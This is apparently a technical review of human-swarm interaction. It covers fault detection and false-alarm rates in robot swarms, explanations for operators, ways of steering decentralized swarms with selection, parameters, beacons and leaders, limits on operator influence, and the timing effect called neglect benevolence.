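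*Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* deals with faults in the information that robots pass to one another. The robots hold a formation behind a leader and relay information about positions from robot to robot. Before a fault occurs, each robot sets up a backup path to the leader through different robots. It then compares the information from the two paths with a statistical test and, if they differ too much, uses the backup until the fault clears. This narrows the search to one path in the network while the fault is still happening. In simulated formations of 20 robots, the method kept intermittent faults from breaking up the formation and raised few false alarms, but it assumes that the leader is working correctly.

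### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a swarm has 100 robots, one of them faulty, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound robots. On average it flags 0.95 faulty robots and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 sound ones. The share of flags that are right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 4.95) = 0.16

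or about one in six. An operator who lands every flagged drone would ground about five sound ones for each faulty one.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Requiring both checks to flag a robot leaves 0.90 correct flags and 0.25 false ones, so nearly four in five flags are correct. But a detector often repeats its mistakes. For example, the robots in Tarapore's test that took up to two minutes to find the flock would have looked abnormal in consecutive ten-second windows.

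At Tarapore's rates, false flags make up a larger share of all flags as the swarm grows. If the swarm flags a faulty robot 89 per cent of the time and each sound one 2 per cent of the time, about 70 per cent of the flags at any moment are correct in a team of 20 with one faulty robot. In a team of 100 with one faulty robot, 31 per cent are correct, and when no robot is faulty, every flag is false.

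An alarm is more likely to be correct when faults are common, but comparing robots with their neighbours works less well when many of them are faulty. In O'Keeffe's swarms of ten, false alarms about worn motors stayed rare when up to five robots wore out together. With six or more, false alarms became more frequent and the method caught slightly fewer real faults. Worn robots were then the majority, so they looked normal compared with one another, and a sound robot could look abnormal.

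### When no robot is defective

A detector that looks for unusual robots fails completely when the rules are at fault. If forty drones circled at the mouth of a valley because of badly chosen zone widths, they would all flash in time and move alike, and the detector would find nothing. If one drone broke away and flew through the valley, as the operator wanted, the detector would flag that drone. It would also miss problems caused by a crosswind or by a wrong instruction in every drone's mission file.

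Some of this tolerance is deliberate. Tarapore and colleagues had whole swarms switch from one behaviour to another, such as from dispersing to flocking, and considered it a success that false alarms stayed at 1 per cent or less. A detector cannot distinguish an ordered change from an unordered one using the robots' movements alone.

Tarapore and colleagues also describe an alternative from Millard and colleagues, in which each robot simulates its neighbours and compares the prediction with what they do. This can reveal a fault that most of the robots share, such as worn motors, because the simulated motors are in good condition. But if the simulation uses the drones' flocking rules, it will predict the circling too, and the comparison will show no difference.

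To detect a fault in the rules, the software needs a statement of the operator's goal that is independent of the rules, such as "all drones past the ridge by 14:00". A missed deadline then raises an alarm but doesn't identify the cause. To look for the cause, an engineer can simulate the flock with every drone working perfectly and check whether it still circles.

### What operators want explained

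Because automated detectors leave so much of the diagnosis to people, some researchers have asked what a swarm should be able to explain to its operator. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, surveyed 26 people who had worked on swarms for at least a year. The survey described a swarm of drones sent to look for survivors after a hurricane. In one incident the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to the search area, and in another it failed to find all the casualties. The experts suggested reasons for the incidents and listed the questions they would ask to find the fault.

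| Subject | Times it appeared in explanations | Times it appeared in questions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the robots | 24 | 18 | How many robots detected the casualties? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Why did the swarm take this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurate is the information the robots exchange? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
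| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why does this group of robots have this task? |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? |

Swarm experts surveyed by Naiseh and colleagues disagreed about why a hypothetical swarm had stopped. One thought the drones were charging as planned, another that they were avoiding obstacles, and another that the faster drones were waiting for the slower ones. All three explanations fit the description, and in each the swarm is working properly. Only 5 of the 100 explanations concerned the swarm's design, so even specialists seldom looked there for the cause. The counts come from two hypothetical incidents, though, and an operator in the middle of a mission may not ask the same questions as these experts.

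Many of the questions were comparative, such as why one group of robots was better for a task than another, or what would happen if the groups swapped. Software for a team that works by auction could use the bids to answer the first question. A flock has no list of rejected alternatives, so its software would have to simulate them.

The experts also saw practical problems. Reading an explanation takes time in an emergency, and larger swarms produce more explanations, most of them irrelevant to the person reading. When radio links are poor, an explanation may be based on missing or old information. One expert thought it might be better not to show an explanation that does not match the swarm's current state.

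### Explaining several drones at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested explanations on a display for four search drones. When a drone detected mist, for example, it flew lower and slower so that its camera stayed useful, and a box on the screen described the event, the drone's response and the reason for it. In an early trial with 26 students, 83 per cent could not follow or check all the events when several happened at once. The designers then put a short label next to each drone, such as the event and its response, and showed the detailed box only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low.

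In the main study, 78 crowd workers each watched one of five videos of about 90 seconds. Two of the videos contained the same pair of simultaneous events, and in both videos one drone reported mist that wasn't there. Of the viewers who saw short labels, 64 per cent were aware of both reports and understood what the drones did in response, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw detailed explanations. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Complaints such as "things happening too fast" were the most common. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving operators the minimum they need for an immediate decision.

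Viewers often believed explanations that were wrong. They answered 62.5 per cent of the questions about the mission correctly when a drone accurately reported mist, but 23 per cent when a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began tracking it. Five of the seven drone specialists who also took part believed the person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened people's tendency to trust automation. But every video included explanations, so the study can't show how viewers would have done without them.

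Showing details only when a drone is unsure also hides the detailed evidence when a drone is confidently wrong, which is when an operator most needs it. In the video with short labels, the drone that wrongly reported mist was confident, so viewers had no detailed evidence to check its claim against.

The drones in this study also made most of their decisions individually. One event and one rule are enough to explain why one drone slowed down in mist, but explaining why a flock has settled on the wrong heading may require the headings of every drone over the previous minute.

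### Language-model explanations

A language model could turn that much data into a few sentences. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) made an early proposal, *LLM2Swarm*, in which each robot has its own language model. The model receives the robot's sensor readings and messages from neighbouring robots, and its replies guide the robot's actions. In simulated demonstrations, the robots detected various anomalies that nobody had described to them beforehand. Strobel and colleagues suggest that operators could ask such a swarm about its collective state in ordinary language and audit its decisions by reading the robots' conversations.

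They also report a small test in which they gave GPT-4o a video of simulated robots moving at random and asked whether the swarm was flocking successfully. The model answered that it was. The test used one video and a 2024 model, and language models have become far more capable since, so it is poor evidence of how often a current model would make this mistake. But the answer was fluent and fitted the question, and an operator who could not see the robots would have had no reason to doubt it.

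Speed is another limit for models that run on the robots. In a hardware trial, Strobel and colleagues got 10 to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second from a small model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. At that rate a fifty-word explanation takes about six seconds, while the line of five robots settles on its wrong heading in little more than one second.

An explanation can be true and still omit the cause, and a more capable model would not change that. If an operator asks each of the five robots in the settled line why it is flying at 4 degrees, each can truthfully answer that it is matching its neighbours. None of these answers mentions the end robot that started 26 degrees off. A summary of them would be that the team agrees on its heading, which would sound reassuring to the operator.

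A language model given only the settled headings could attribute the drift to one bad starting value, a jammed robot or a mistyped course, and each explanation would fit the data equally well. To tell these causes apart, it needs the logs from the first second, with the clocks aligned. The operator should also see which records an explanation is based on and how old they are. One of Naiseh's experts wanted swarm software to measure how sound an explanation is before showing it.

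An operator can test an explanation by checking what else would have to be true if it were correct. If a crosswind is making the flock drift, the drift will change sides when the flock turns round. If a jammed robot is the cause, the flock will creep back to the wrong heading after a new order. An explanation that only fits the behaviour already observed may fail such a test. Testing takes time and battery power, however, and a flock that must cross a valley before its batteries run low may not be able to turn round.

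## Steering a team that has no central controller

An operator who has worked out why forty drones are circling at the mouth of a valley still can't simply order the flock to fly through it. Each drone's software contains rules about its neighbours and nothing about where the group should go, so someone has to translate the order into behaviour that individual drones can carry out. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues noted in *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013) that it is usually hard to work out which individual behaviour will produce the group behaviour the operator wants.

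The operator may also be unable to reach most of the drones. In Kolling and colleagues' simulations, an operator could see and instruct a robot only while a chain of neighbours linked it to a base station. Some swarms accept no commands at all. Yadav, Jörg and Jain call these "ungovernable" in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), and give the example of a flock of birds over an airfield.

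Operators therefore have to influence a swarm indirectly. Kolling and colleagues distinguish four ways of doing so: switching robots to another behaviour, changing the parameters of their rules, placing signals in the environment, and continuously steering a few members that the others react to. (Commands that name a task and leave the team to divide the work need robots that can plan or bargain, which a simple flock cannot do.)

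### Switching the behaviour

In the most direct method, the operator draws a rectangle around some robots on a map, as in a computer strategy game, and picks a behaviour for them. Kolling and colleagues offered seven behaviours: stop, move to a point, move away from a point, gather, spread out evenly, wander at random, and agree on a common heading. The message contains only the name of the behaviour and sometimes a point or direction. It goes directly to the selected robots and affects the others only when their neighbours start to move differently. The same robots stay selected wherever they go.

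The operator can use this method to get round a fault without repairing it. If the forty drones are circling because their zone widths were badly chosen, or waiting for a drone that never took off, the operator can order them all to a point beyond the valley. That order also works if one drone has a stuck rudder, because drones flying to a point do not copy their neighbours' headings. Ordering them to agree on a common heading would be a poor choice in that case, since the stuck drone's heading would enter every average.

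The main risk is selecting only some of the drones. If the rectangle catches only 25 of the 40, those 25 leave and the other 15 keep circling. Kolling and colleagues prevented such splits with software that blocked any move that would break a necessary radio link. With that safeguard, the 25 drones could go only as far as their links to the other 15 allowed.

### Changing the parameters

An operator can also broadcast a new value for a parameter in the robots' rules, such as the width of the zone of orientation. Every robot that receives the message applies it, so the operator does not need to know where any of them are. This method suits problems caused by the rules themselves. It is a poor fix for a stuck rudder, because a wider zone would spread the fault's effect to more robots. Collective memory may also keep the group in its new pattern after the operator restores the old value.

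Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, describe a case where a broadcast works well. Their simulated robots choose a site for a new base in the way honeybees choose a nest. Scouts return to a central hub and advertise the sites they have found, which recruits other robots to inspect them. If the robots keep advertising poor sites, the operator can shorten the time they spend advertising, which sends more of them out to search. The operator can do this without knowing where the good sites are, but must understand how the robots' timings affect the swarm's choice, and Crandall and colleagues doubt that novices could manage this.

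A broadcast also treats every robot alike. Goodrich and colleagues had one operator guide 100 simulated fish to food, either by setting parameters or by chasing them with a single predator. With parameters, the fish spread out and ate as they went, which was faster than using the predator in all four layouts of food. But the parameter method's completion time rose steeply as the food became concentrated in a few large containers, while the predator method took about as long as before. Spreading out is inefficient when most of the food is in ten places, and no single setting could hold a school at one container and then send it to the next.

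*Fluidic Body* (2026), by Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, describes a newer interface that lets the operator adjust parameters with hand movements, without having to think about numbers. A camera tracks the operator's hand, and 16 small robots on a table fill the area under its outline as if they were a liquid, so the hand controls where the group goes. Opening the hand lowers the liquid's viscosity (how strongly each robot matches its neighbours' velocity) and its density, so the robots spread out and slip around obstacles. Closing it raises both, so they pack together and can push things.

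Neither setting was best for every task. In automated trials, the soft group got past obstacles in 49 of 50 attempts and the hard group in 35. The soft group pushed an object to its goal in 18 of 50 attempts and the hard group in all 50. In virtual reality, 17 people had two minutes to push an object out of the way and bring the whole group through the gap. All 17 succeeded with the fluid method, and 8 succeeded with a method in which each robot followed one joint of the hand. People succeeded equally often with both methods when the task was only to avoid obstacles or only to push an object. The methods differed in more than softness, so we can't tell from this study how much of the gain came from changing the softness. The system is also not fully decentralized, because one program plans routes around obstacles for the whole table.

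### Placing signals in the environment

The third method influences the robots indirectly by changing what they sense around them. The operator places a virtual beacon on the map, and any robot within its range adopts the beacon's assigned behaviour. Virtual pheromones work similarly, as marks that only the robots can detect. In one of the autonomous swarms that Kolling and colleagues simulated, a robot following a wall left a trail that lasted eight seconds and kept other robots from following the same wall.

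A beacon affects any robot that enters its area, whereas a selection affects only the robots the operator has chosen. An attracting beacon that covered one side of the circling flock would draw in each drone as it came round, without the operator needing to know which drone was where. Beacons are therefore useful when every robot that reaches a spot should do the same thing, such as take a safe path around an obstacle. They can also give robots information they lack, such as warning of a threat they cannot yet sense. But a beacon also affects robots the operator did not mean to influence, and it continues to do so until someone removes it.

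Kolling and colleagues compared selection and beacons in an experiment with 32 people, mostly students. Each person used one method, practised for 25 minutes and then ran seven five-minute missions on five maps. The robots had to find points of information that appeared at random and lost value while no robot was near. With 100 robots, the mean score was 779 for selection and 627 for beacons. A simple autonomous swarm, whose robots wandered at random and stopped at any point they saw, scored 847. On the four maps with obstacles, selection scored 719, beacons 590 and the autonomous swarm 695.

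Selection thus seems to work better than the autonomous swarm where there are obstacles, as Kolling and colleagues reported from the 2012 version of the experiment. Operators compare less well with other autonomous swarms. The table gives the share of the available information that 100 robots collected.

| Map | Selection | Beacons | Wandering at random | Wandering, but stopping at points | Best autonomous swarm |
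|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49% | 38% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 53% |
| Cluttered | 36% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 60% |
| Structured | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 42% |
| Cluttered and structured | 37% | 34% | 35% | 33% | 61% |

On the first two maps, the operators did worse than robots left to wander on their own. On the other three, neither method differed reliably from the two simple swarms. On every map, the best swarm beat the operators. Its robots repelled one another and moved towards points they detected. This comparison favours the algorithms, because their designers knew the task in advance. Kolling and colleagues gave the operators only general-purpose behaviours, to imitate an unforeseen mission.

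Beacons probably did worse than selection because each one affected too many robots. An average beacon instruction changed the behaviour of about 30 robots, compared with 10 for a selection. Beacon operators gave fewer instructions (39 per mission compared with 56) but caused more than twice as many changes of behaviour (1,027 compared with 428). Beacon operators whose instructions affected more robots tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.45), but selection showed no such pattern.

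Scores also fell more with beacons than with selection as the swarm grew. Kolling and colleagues made the robots in larger swarms individually weaker so that every swarm had about the same total ability, and the simple autonomous swarm scored about the same at every size. Trend lines fitted to the scores fell by about 120 points for selection operators and about 220 for beacon operators between 50 and 200 robots. The 2012 paper had suggested that beacons might be better for large swarms, but the fuller analysis suggests the opposite.

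### Leading and chasing

An operator can also steer a few robots continuously. The others follow a steered robot if it acts as a leader and flee from it if it acts as a predator. The operator sends commands only to the steered robots, and the effect spreads through the rules the robots already use to respond to their neighbours.

A leader acts like a robot with jammed steering, eventually turning a line of five averaging robots to its own heading. If the line has settled 4 degrees off course and the operator holds an end robot at 0, all five converge on 0, as slowly as they would follow a jammed robot. This corrects an error caused by a bad starting value in any of the robots. It does not correct one caused by a jammed robot, because the leader and the jammed robot hold different headings and the line drifts apart.

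This example assumes that the robots keep the same neighbours. Goodrich and colleagues let the neighbours change in a simulated school of fish that followed Couzin's rules. A fish near the leader or predator reacted only to it, except to avoid collisions. Over two minutes, each fish was under the leader's influence about 75 per cent of the time, but under the predator's less than a third of the time, because fleeing takes a fish out of range. The school ate more with a leader, and the operator found it easier to control. These results come from one person and a few runs.

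Predators can split a group, which leaders mostly cannot do. Splitting helps if there are two jobs to do, or if a travelling flock should open up around a dangerous spot, but it is a hazard if the operator wants to keep the flock together. An operator who chased the circling drones towards the valley could send some through it and scatter the others.

Leaders can split a group too. When Goodrich and colleagues made the fish treat a leader like any other neighbour, one or two leaders hardly moved a group of fifty. The fish tended either to ignore the leaders or to break up. Circling groups were especially hard to lead, because the leaders left the circle behind when they went to the goal. This method would therefore work badly for the flock at the valley mouth, unless the operator first got it travelling some other way.

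Goodrich and colleagues tested what they call stakeholders, which are attracted to the goal but also respond to their neighbours. Five or more stakeholders brought the group closer to the goal than the same number of leaders that ignored the group. Stakeholders stay with the group and so keep influencing it.

A leader can be a real robot or a virtual one, which is a moving point that the operator broadcasts to every robot near it. Goodrich and colleagues had two operators guide 100 simulated robots with each kind of leader, and blocked up to 99 per cent of the operators' messages. Performance fell much less with real leaders. A real leader that receives one message can act on it and attract its neighbours on its own, while followers of a virtual leader drift apart whenever a broadcast fails to arrive. The simulation assumed perfect communication between robots, so jamming that also blocked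 those links would remove much of the advantage.

### How a leader's command spreads

Averaging is slow, but designers can replace it. *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amirpour Amraii and colleagues, 2013) compared it with flooding, in which each robot copies the speed and direction of the leader, or of the first neighbour to have copied the leader. In the line of five, flooding would bring the far robot onto the leader's heading in four rounds, by which time averaging would have turned it less than halfway. Operators did significantly better with flooding, but averaging kept the swarm better connected and had some advantages at low speeds.

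Flooding also copies mistakes. If the second robot misreads the leader's heading by 3 degrees, every robot behind it flies 3 degrees off, whereas a robot that averages several neighbours reduces the error. *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* reports the same trade-off, in which averaging converges much more slowly than flooding and is only slightly more tolerant of noise.

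The leaders can change during a mission. In *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (2014), by Walker, Amirpour Amraii and colleagues, the software chose new leaders as the swarm moved, so that every robot stayed within a fixed number of hops (steps from one robot to its neighbour) of a leader. Operators reached far fewer goals when the limit rose from one hop to two, but raising it to three made no statistically significant difference. A companion experiment, *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents* (2014), extended this to four hops with the same result. Sensing errors in that experiment also caused operators more trouble when there were fewer leaders.

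These guarantees require very different numbers of leaders. Forty drones in single file need 14 leaders if each drone must be next to one, 8 if each must be within two hops, 6 for three hops and 5 for four. A designer who can't provide 14 radio links to the operator may therefore lose little by using five, at least with accurate sensors. However, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the looser guarantees are equally good.

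### Driving a helper robot

When operators cannot control a swarm directly, they can control only something outside it. Inspired by sheepdogs, Yadav and colleagues asked 24 people in virtual reality to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen within 90 seconds, using a helper robot that the animals avoided. In one condition, people steered the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for four commands (circle left, circle right, drive and stop), and the helper planned its own path.

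People penned about 20 animals on average with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the commands, at 9.66 compared with 11.87 on a 21-point scale. Tightly grouped flocks were easier to pen than loose ones, but the benefit of the commands did not differ reliably between the two.

The commands did better because they contained knowledge that joystick users had to supply themselves. For "drive", the software draws the smallest convex outline around the flock, finds its centre, and sends the helper to a point just outside the flock on the side opposite the pen. If the centre is 60 metres from the pen, the flock extends 10 metres beyond the centre, and the clearance is 5 metres, the helper goes to a point 75 metres from the pen and pushes from there. The software keeps recalculating this point as the flock moves.

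The same calculation fails when a flock splits, as the loose flocks did. The software takes the average of the outline's corners as the centre. If one of six corners is a straggler 60 metres away, the centre moves about 10 metres towards it, and the software calculates a flock radius of about 50 metres. The helper then stands too far back to push most of the animals, so Yadav and colleagues had to make the software ignore groups of fewer than three.

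Fourteen of the 24 participants preferred the commands, and 14 said their ideal controls would combine commands with direct driving. The second result is perhaps more useful to a designer, because participants wanted to take over when the flock split or the helper circled too tightly. The simulated field was flat and empty, and the software always had every animal's exact position, which it would not have with real birds.

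### The cost of a powerful operator

Strengthening any of these methods gives the operator more control but can make the swarm more dependent on the operator. A swarm can tolerate the loss of some members because no single one is essential, but Crandall and colleagues describe an operator who can override all the robots as a potential single point of failure. They expect fault tolerance to fall as the operator's influence rises, though their curves showing this are hypothetical.

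If every drone gives the ordered heading a large weight when it averages headings, a drone with jammed steering can hardly pull the flock off course. But if one drone is turning away from a cliff that it alone has detected, the same weight takes the others into the cliff. The others receive the same headings in both cases, so no single weight lets them both resist a faulty drone and follow one that has detected a danger.

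In 2019, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tested the dilemma in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, using simulated robots that choose a site as honeybees do. They gave a simulated operator one of two beacons. The weak one attracted only robots that were already exploring nearby. The strong one also called robots out of the hub and made them ignore sites elsewhere. The operator insisted on a single site throughout the run. With the strong beacon, the swarm chose the operator's site, however poor. With the weak one, it chose the best site more often, despite the operator's insistence.

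In a second test, the operator did not know that robot-destroying traps surrounded the best site. The swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80 per cent with the strong one.

Crandall and colleagues proposed several limits on the operator's influence. Beacons expire, robots ignore them some of the time, and the operator has to wait before placing another. These limits prevent a distracted operator from leaving the swarm stuck, and they mean that a mistake has to be repeated to have a lasting effect. Ashcraft and colleagues added a limit that depends on what happens to the robots. When a beacon calls robots out of the hub, only one to five of them, depending on the distance, may leave in that direction until robots come back from there, so if a trap destroys the first few, no more follow.

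They compared three arrangements, all with the strong beacon, on three maps where the unaided swarm found the best site in 34 per cent of runs. The operator could place eight beacons at a time, one at a time, or one at a time with the cap on departures. The operator's own map was either accurate, missing some sites including the best, or wrong about the quality of most sites. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site.

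| Arrangement | Simulated operator who never changes target | Simulated operator who learns from the robots' reports | 36 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 33% | 46% | 69% |
| One beacon | 34% | 42% | 61% |
| One beacon with the cap | 52% | 63% | 50% |

Both simulated operators did best with the cap, but people did worst with it. For people, the overall differences between arrangements were not statistically significant, but the effect of the arrangement did depend on the quality of the map. With accurate maps, people succeeded in 11 of 12 trials with one beacon and 6 of 12 with eight. With mislabelled maps, they succeeded in 11 of 12 with eight beacons, 7 with one and 5 with the cap. Although having eight beacons could spread a mistake, people also used them to explore and check the map, which helped them discover mistakes. The simulated operators did not do this.

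Ashcraft and colleagues also found that a cap can block a correction the swarm needs. Sometimes the robots split between two sites of similar quality, and an operator with the cap could not send enough robots to either site to break the tie. Six of the 36 capped trials ended without a choice, compared with one of 36 with a single uncapped beacon. With eight beacons, seven trials ended this way, partly because some operators kept calling robots to so many places that the robots never settled.

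The cap on departures works against dangerous directions because robots fail to return from them, which sets those directions apart from safe ones. In a tie, there is no comparable evidence to separate a helpful push from a harmful one, so the cap limits both equally. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest letting the operator make the final choice, since people spent much of each trial trying to bring the swarm to a decision. That would break ties, but an operator with a mislabelled map who decided before the robots reported back could commit all 100 to a poor site.

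## When to intervene

Even the right command can make things worse if it reaches the team at the wrong time. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) shows two simulated runs in which a new goal comes up while a swarm is already moving. When the operator sends the goal immediately, the swarm splits and only four robots reach it. When the operator waits before sending the same command, all the robots reach the goal.

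A decentralized team takes time to respond to a command because each robot adjusts to its neighbours over many rounds. Until the robots finish adjusting, their headings differ and some may be drifting out of range. Another command during this time adds to the remaining disagreement, so a team may do better if the operator waits before giving it. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) called this property neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*.

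The name plays on neglect tolerance, an older term for how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance drops. Research on independent robots assumes that performance only falls while the operator is away. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) pairs this decline with interaction efficiency, which describes how performance recovers once the operator returns. Brown and colleagues used neglect tolerance to estimate how many flocks one person could manage.

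A team can need time to settle and also drift if left alone too long. For example, if a flock needs eight seconds to agree on a turn and drifts off course after nineteen, the operator should return between the eighth and nineteenth seconds.

### A formation that passes its new goal

A simple illustration shows how waiting can save time. Suppose one coordinate of a formation, its distance along a valley in metres, is moving from 0 towards 10 and closes the remaining gap at a rate of 10 per cent per second. After t seconds it has reached

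x = 10(1 − e^(−0.1t))

Just as the formation sets off, the operator learns that the goal should be 4. Once the robots receive the new goal, the formation closes the gap to 4 at the same rate, and we can count it as having arrived when it is within 0.1 of 4. If the command takes effect after s seconds, the rest of the journey takes

10 ln(|4 − x(s)| / 0.1)

seconds. A command at the start leaves a gap of 4, so the formation needs 10 ln 40, or about 37 seconds.

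| Command takes effect after | Position at that moment | Formation arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 37 seconds |
| 4.1 seconds | 3.4 | 23 seconds |
| 5.1 seconds | 4.0 | 5.1 seconds |
| 6.1 seconds | 4.6 | 23 seconds |
| 8.5 seconds | 5.7 | 37 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 8.6 | 58 seconds |

The formation's speed is proportional to its distance from its goal, so it reaches position 4 sooner when its goal is 10 than when its goal is 4. An operator can therefore wait 5.1 seconds and stop the formation as it passes 4. Missing that moment by one second delays arrival by about 18 seconds, but the formation still arrives sooner than it would after an immediate command. If the operator waits more than 8.5 seconds, it arrives later than it would have after an immediate command, and each further second of waiting adds to the delay.

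Waiting helps here only because the new goal, 4, lies on the way to 10. If the new goal were 15 or −4, an immediate command would always be best. The formation in the illustration also stops instantly, whereas real drones have momentum and would overshoot.

Waiting saves less time when several coordinates have to be right at once. Suppose a second coordinate is also moving from 0 to 10, and its new goal is 8, which it passes after 16.1 seconds. The best compromise is to command after 9.2 seconds, which brings both coordinates within 0.1 of their goals after 39 seconds, compared with 44 for an immediate command. Waiting therefore saves five seconds, instead of 32 with one coordinate, and a formation of forty drones has at least eighty coordinates to get right.

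### The result for linear systems

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines the idea formally. The definition takes as given the team's rules of motion, a performance measure such as time to the goal, one operator input, and the desired goal states. A state of the team is neglect benevolent if applying the input in that state makes performance worse than applying it later, and the team exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. In the illustration, every position from 0 to just short of 4 is neglect benevolent when the new goal is 4, but no position is when the new goal is 15.

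They then proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, which Sycara, one of the paper's four authors, describes as all stable linear time-invariant systems. In a linear time-invariant system, the rate of change is a weighted sum of the current values and the input, with weights that never change. In a stable one, the values settle down. The team of robots that average their headings with fixed neighbours behaves much like this. A flock that follows Couzin's three zones does not, and neither does one whose members keep gaining and losing neighbours, because its weights change with every new link. The proof does not cover such flocks, though they may still benefit from a pause.

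The theorem also does not give the size of the benefit. It guarantees that waiting helps for some state and some goal, but the operator's actual state and goal may not be among them. To find out, the operator has to calculate the best moment for the particular case, and Nagavalli and colleagues provide an algorithm for this. In one simulated change of formation, the best moment for the command was 20.6 seconds into the movement, and a command at 10 seconds was too early.

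They also showed that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator waits. The same is true in the one-coordinate illustration, where the formation must receive its command between 2.9 and 6.9 seconds after setting off to arrive within 30 seconds, so an operator who reacts instantly misses the deadline.

A student poster, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Thome, 2014), applied the idea to physical robots. Several TurtleBots, which are small wheeled research robots, moved towards a square formation, and software calculated when to send the command to form a line instead. The poster reports a successful demonstration but gives no measurements of how much time the wait saved.

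### How well people judge the moment

An operator without such software has to judge by eye when to intervene. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) tested whether people can do this in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*. Participants watched a swarm move from random positions into one formation and chose when to redirect it to another, aiming for the swarm to complete the second formation as early as possible. With practice, they learned to approximate the best moment.

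Nothing in the swarm's appearance marks that moment. People recognize a group mainly because its members move alike, and Sycara notes that robots changing formation give few such cues because each heads for its own place. But when robots form up by consensus, each can subtract its assigned place in the formation from its actual position and average the result with its neighbours' until all the results match. Nagavalli and colleagues found that displaying such consensus values could improve people's timing.

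Li, Nam and colleagues report in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* that people in the same study almost always gave the command before the best moment. This may be less of a mistake than it looks, because in the illustration an operator who commands too early arrives after 37 seconds at worst, while the delay from commanding too late has no limit. Someone who is unsure of the best moment therefore has a good reason to err on the early side.

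Experience may teach operators to wait before intervening. In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*, Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016) had operators help 25 simulated e-pucks gather into one cluster in an arena with two walls. The operators received sensor data from only one robot at a time. Without help, the largest cluster contained 42 per cent of the robots after ten minutes. Three experts from the development team raised this to 85 per cent on average, whereas untrained people managed between 45 and 59 per cent.

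The experts waited 43 seconds on average before intervening, compared with 3 to 12 seconds for the untrained groups. Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues interpret the pause as a sign that experienced operators had learned about neglect benevolence, the benefit of leaving robots alone for a while. If the robots first gather on their own, the operator has fewer groups to bring together. But there were only three experts, who also spent more of their time checking sensors and less driving robots, so the study cannot show how much the pause contributed to their results.

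### The latency experiment

The original evidence for neglect benevolence comes from an experiment on communication delay, or latency. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to search an open area of 100 by 100 metres with 40 simulated wheeled robots. The area contained 40 targets, and a target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered swarm found few of them.

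Operators could stop the robots or broadcast a heading. The software made each robot misread the heading by a random error, often tens of degrees, to imitate poor navigation equipment. Every two seconds, each robot then averaged its heading with those of neighbours within four metres. A third command kept the swarm together by making robots back away from neighbours closer than 1.5 metres and approach those farther than 3 metres.

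Each person searched under three conditions, in random order. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old, so operators saw the effect of a command only after 20 seconds. The third had the same delays but added a predictive display.

The predictive display showed where the robots would be when a command sent now would reach them, 20 seconds after the moment shown on the screen. The software drew a pale shadow of each robot up to ten metres ahead by extending its path in a straight line at its constant speed of half a metre per second. If the operator had sent a command three seconds earlier, the shadows went only 17 seconds ahead, because the robots would then start to turn. The straight lines did not account for the robots averaging their headings, so they were probably least accurate just after a command.

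| Average per search | No delay | Delay | Delay and predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of the target-rich region (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay caused a statistically significant drop of about three in the number of targets found. With the predictive display, people recovered about two thirds of that loss, and their results did not differ significantly from those without delay. Twenty-one people are too few to rule out a small remaining loss, so these results don't establish Walker and colleagues' conclusion that the display removed the problem entirely.

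The last two rows of the table are the evidence for neglect benevolence. People facing a delay waited to see what their last command had done, so they gave about a third fewer commands. Their swarms had more time to settle after each one and had significantly higher algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well a network holds together. Every new heading made the robots misread a direction again, and the errors took several rounds of averaging to correct.

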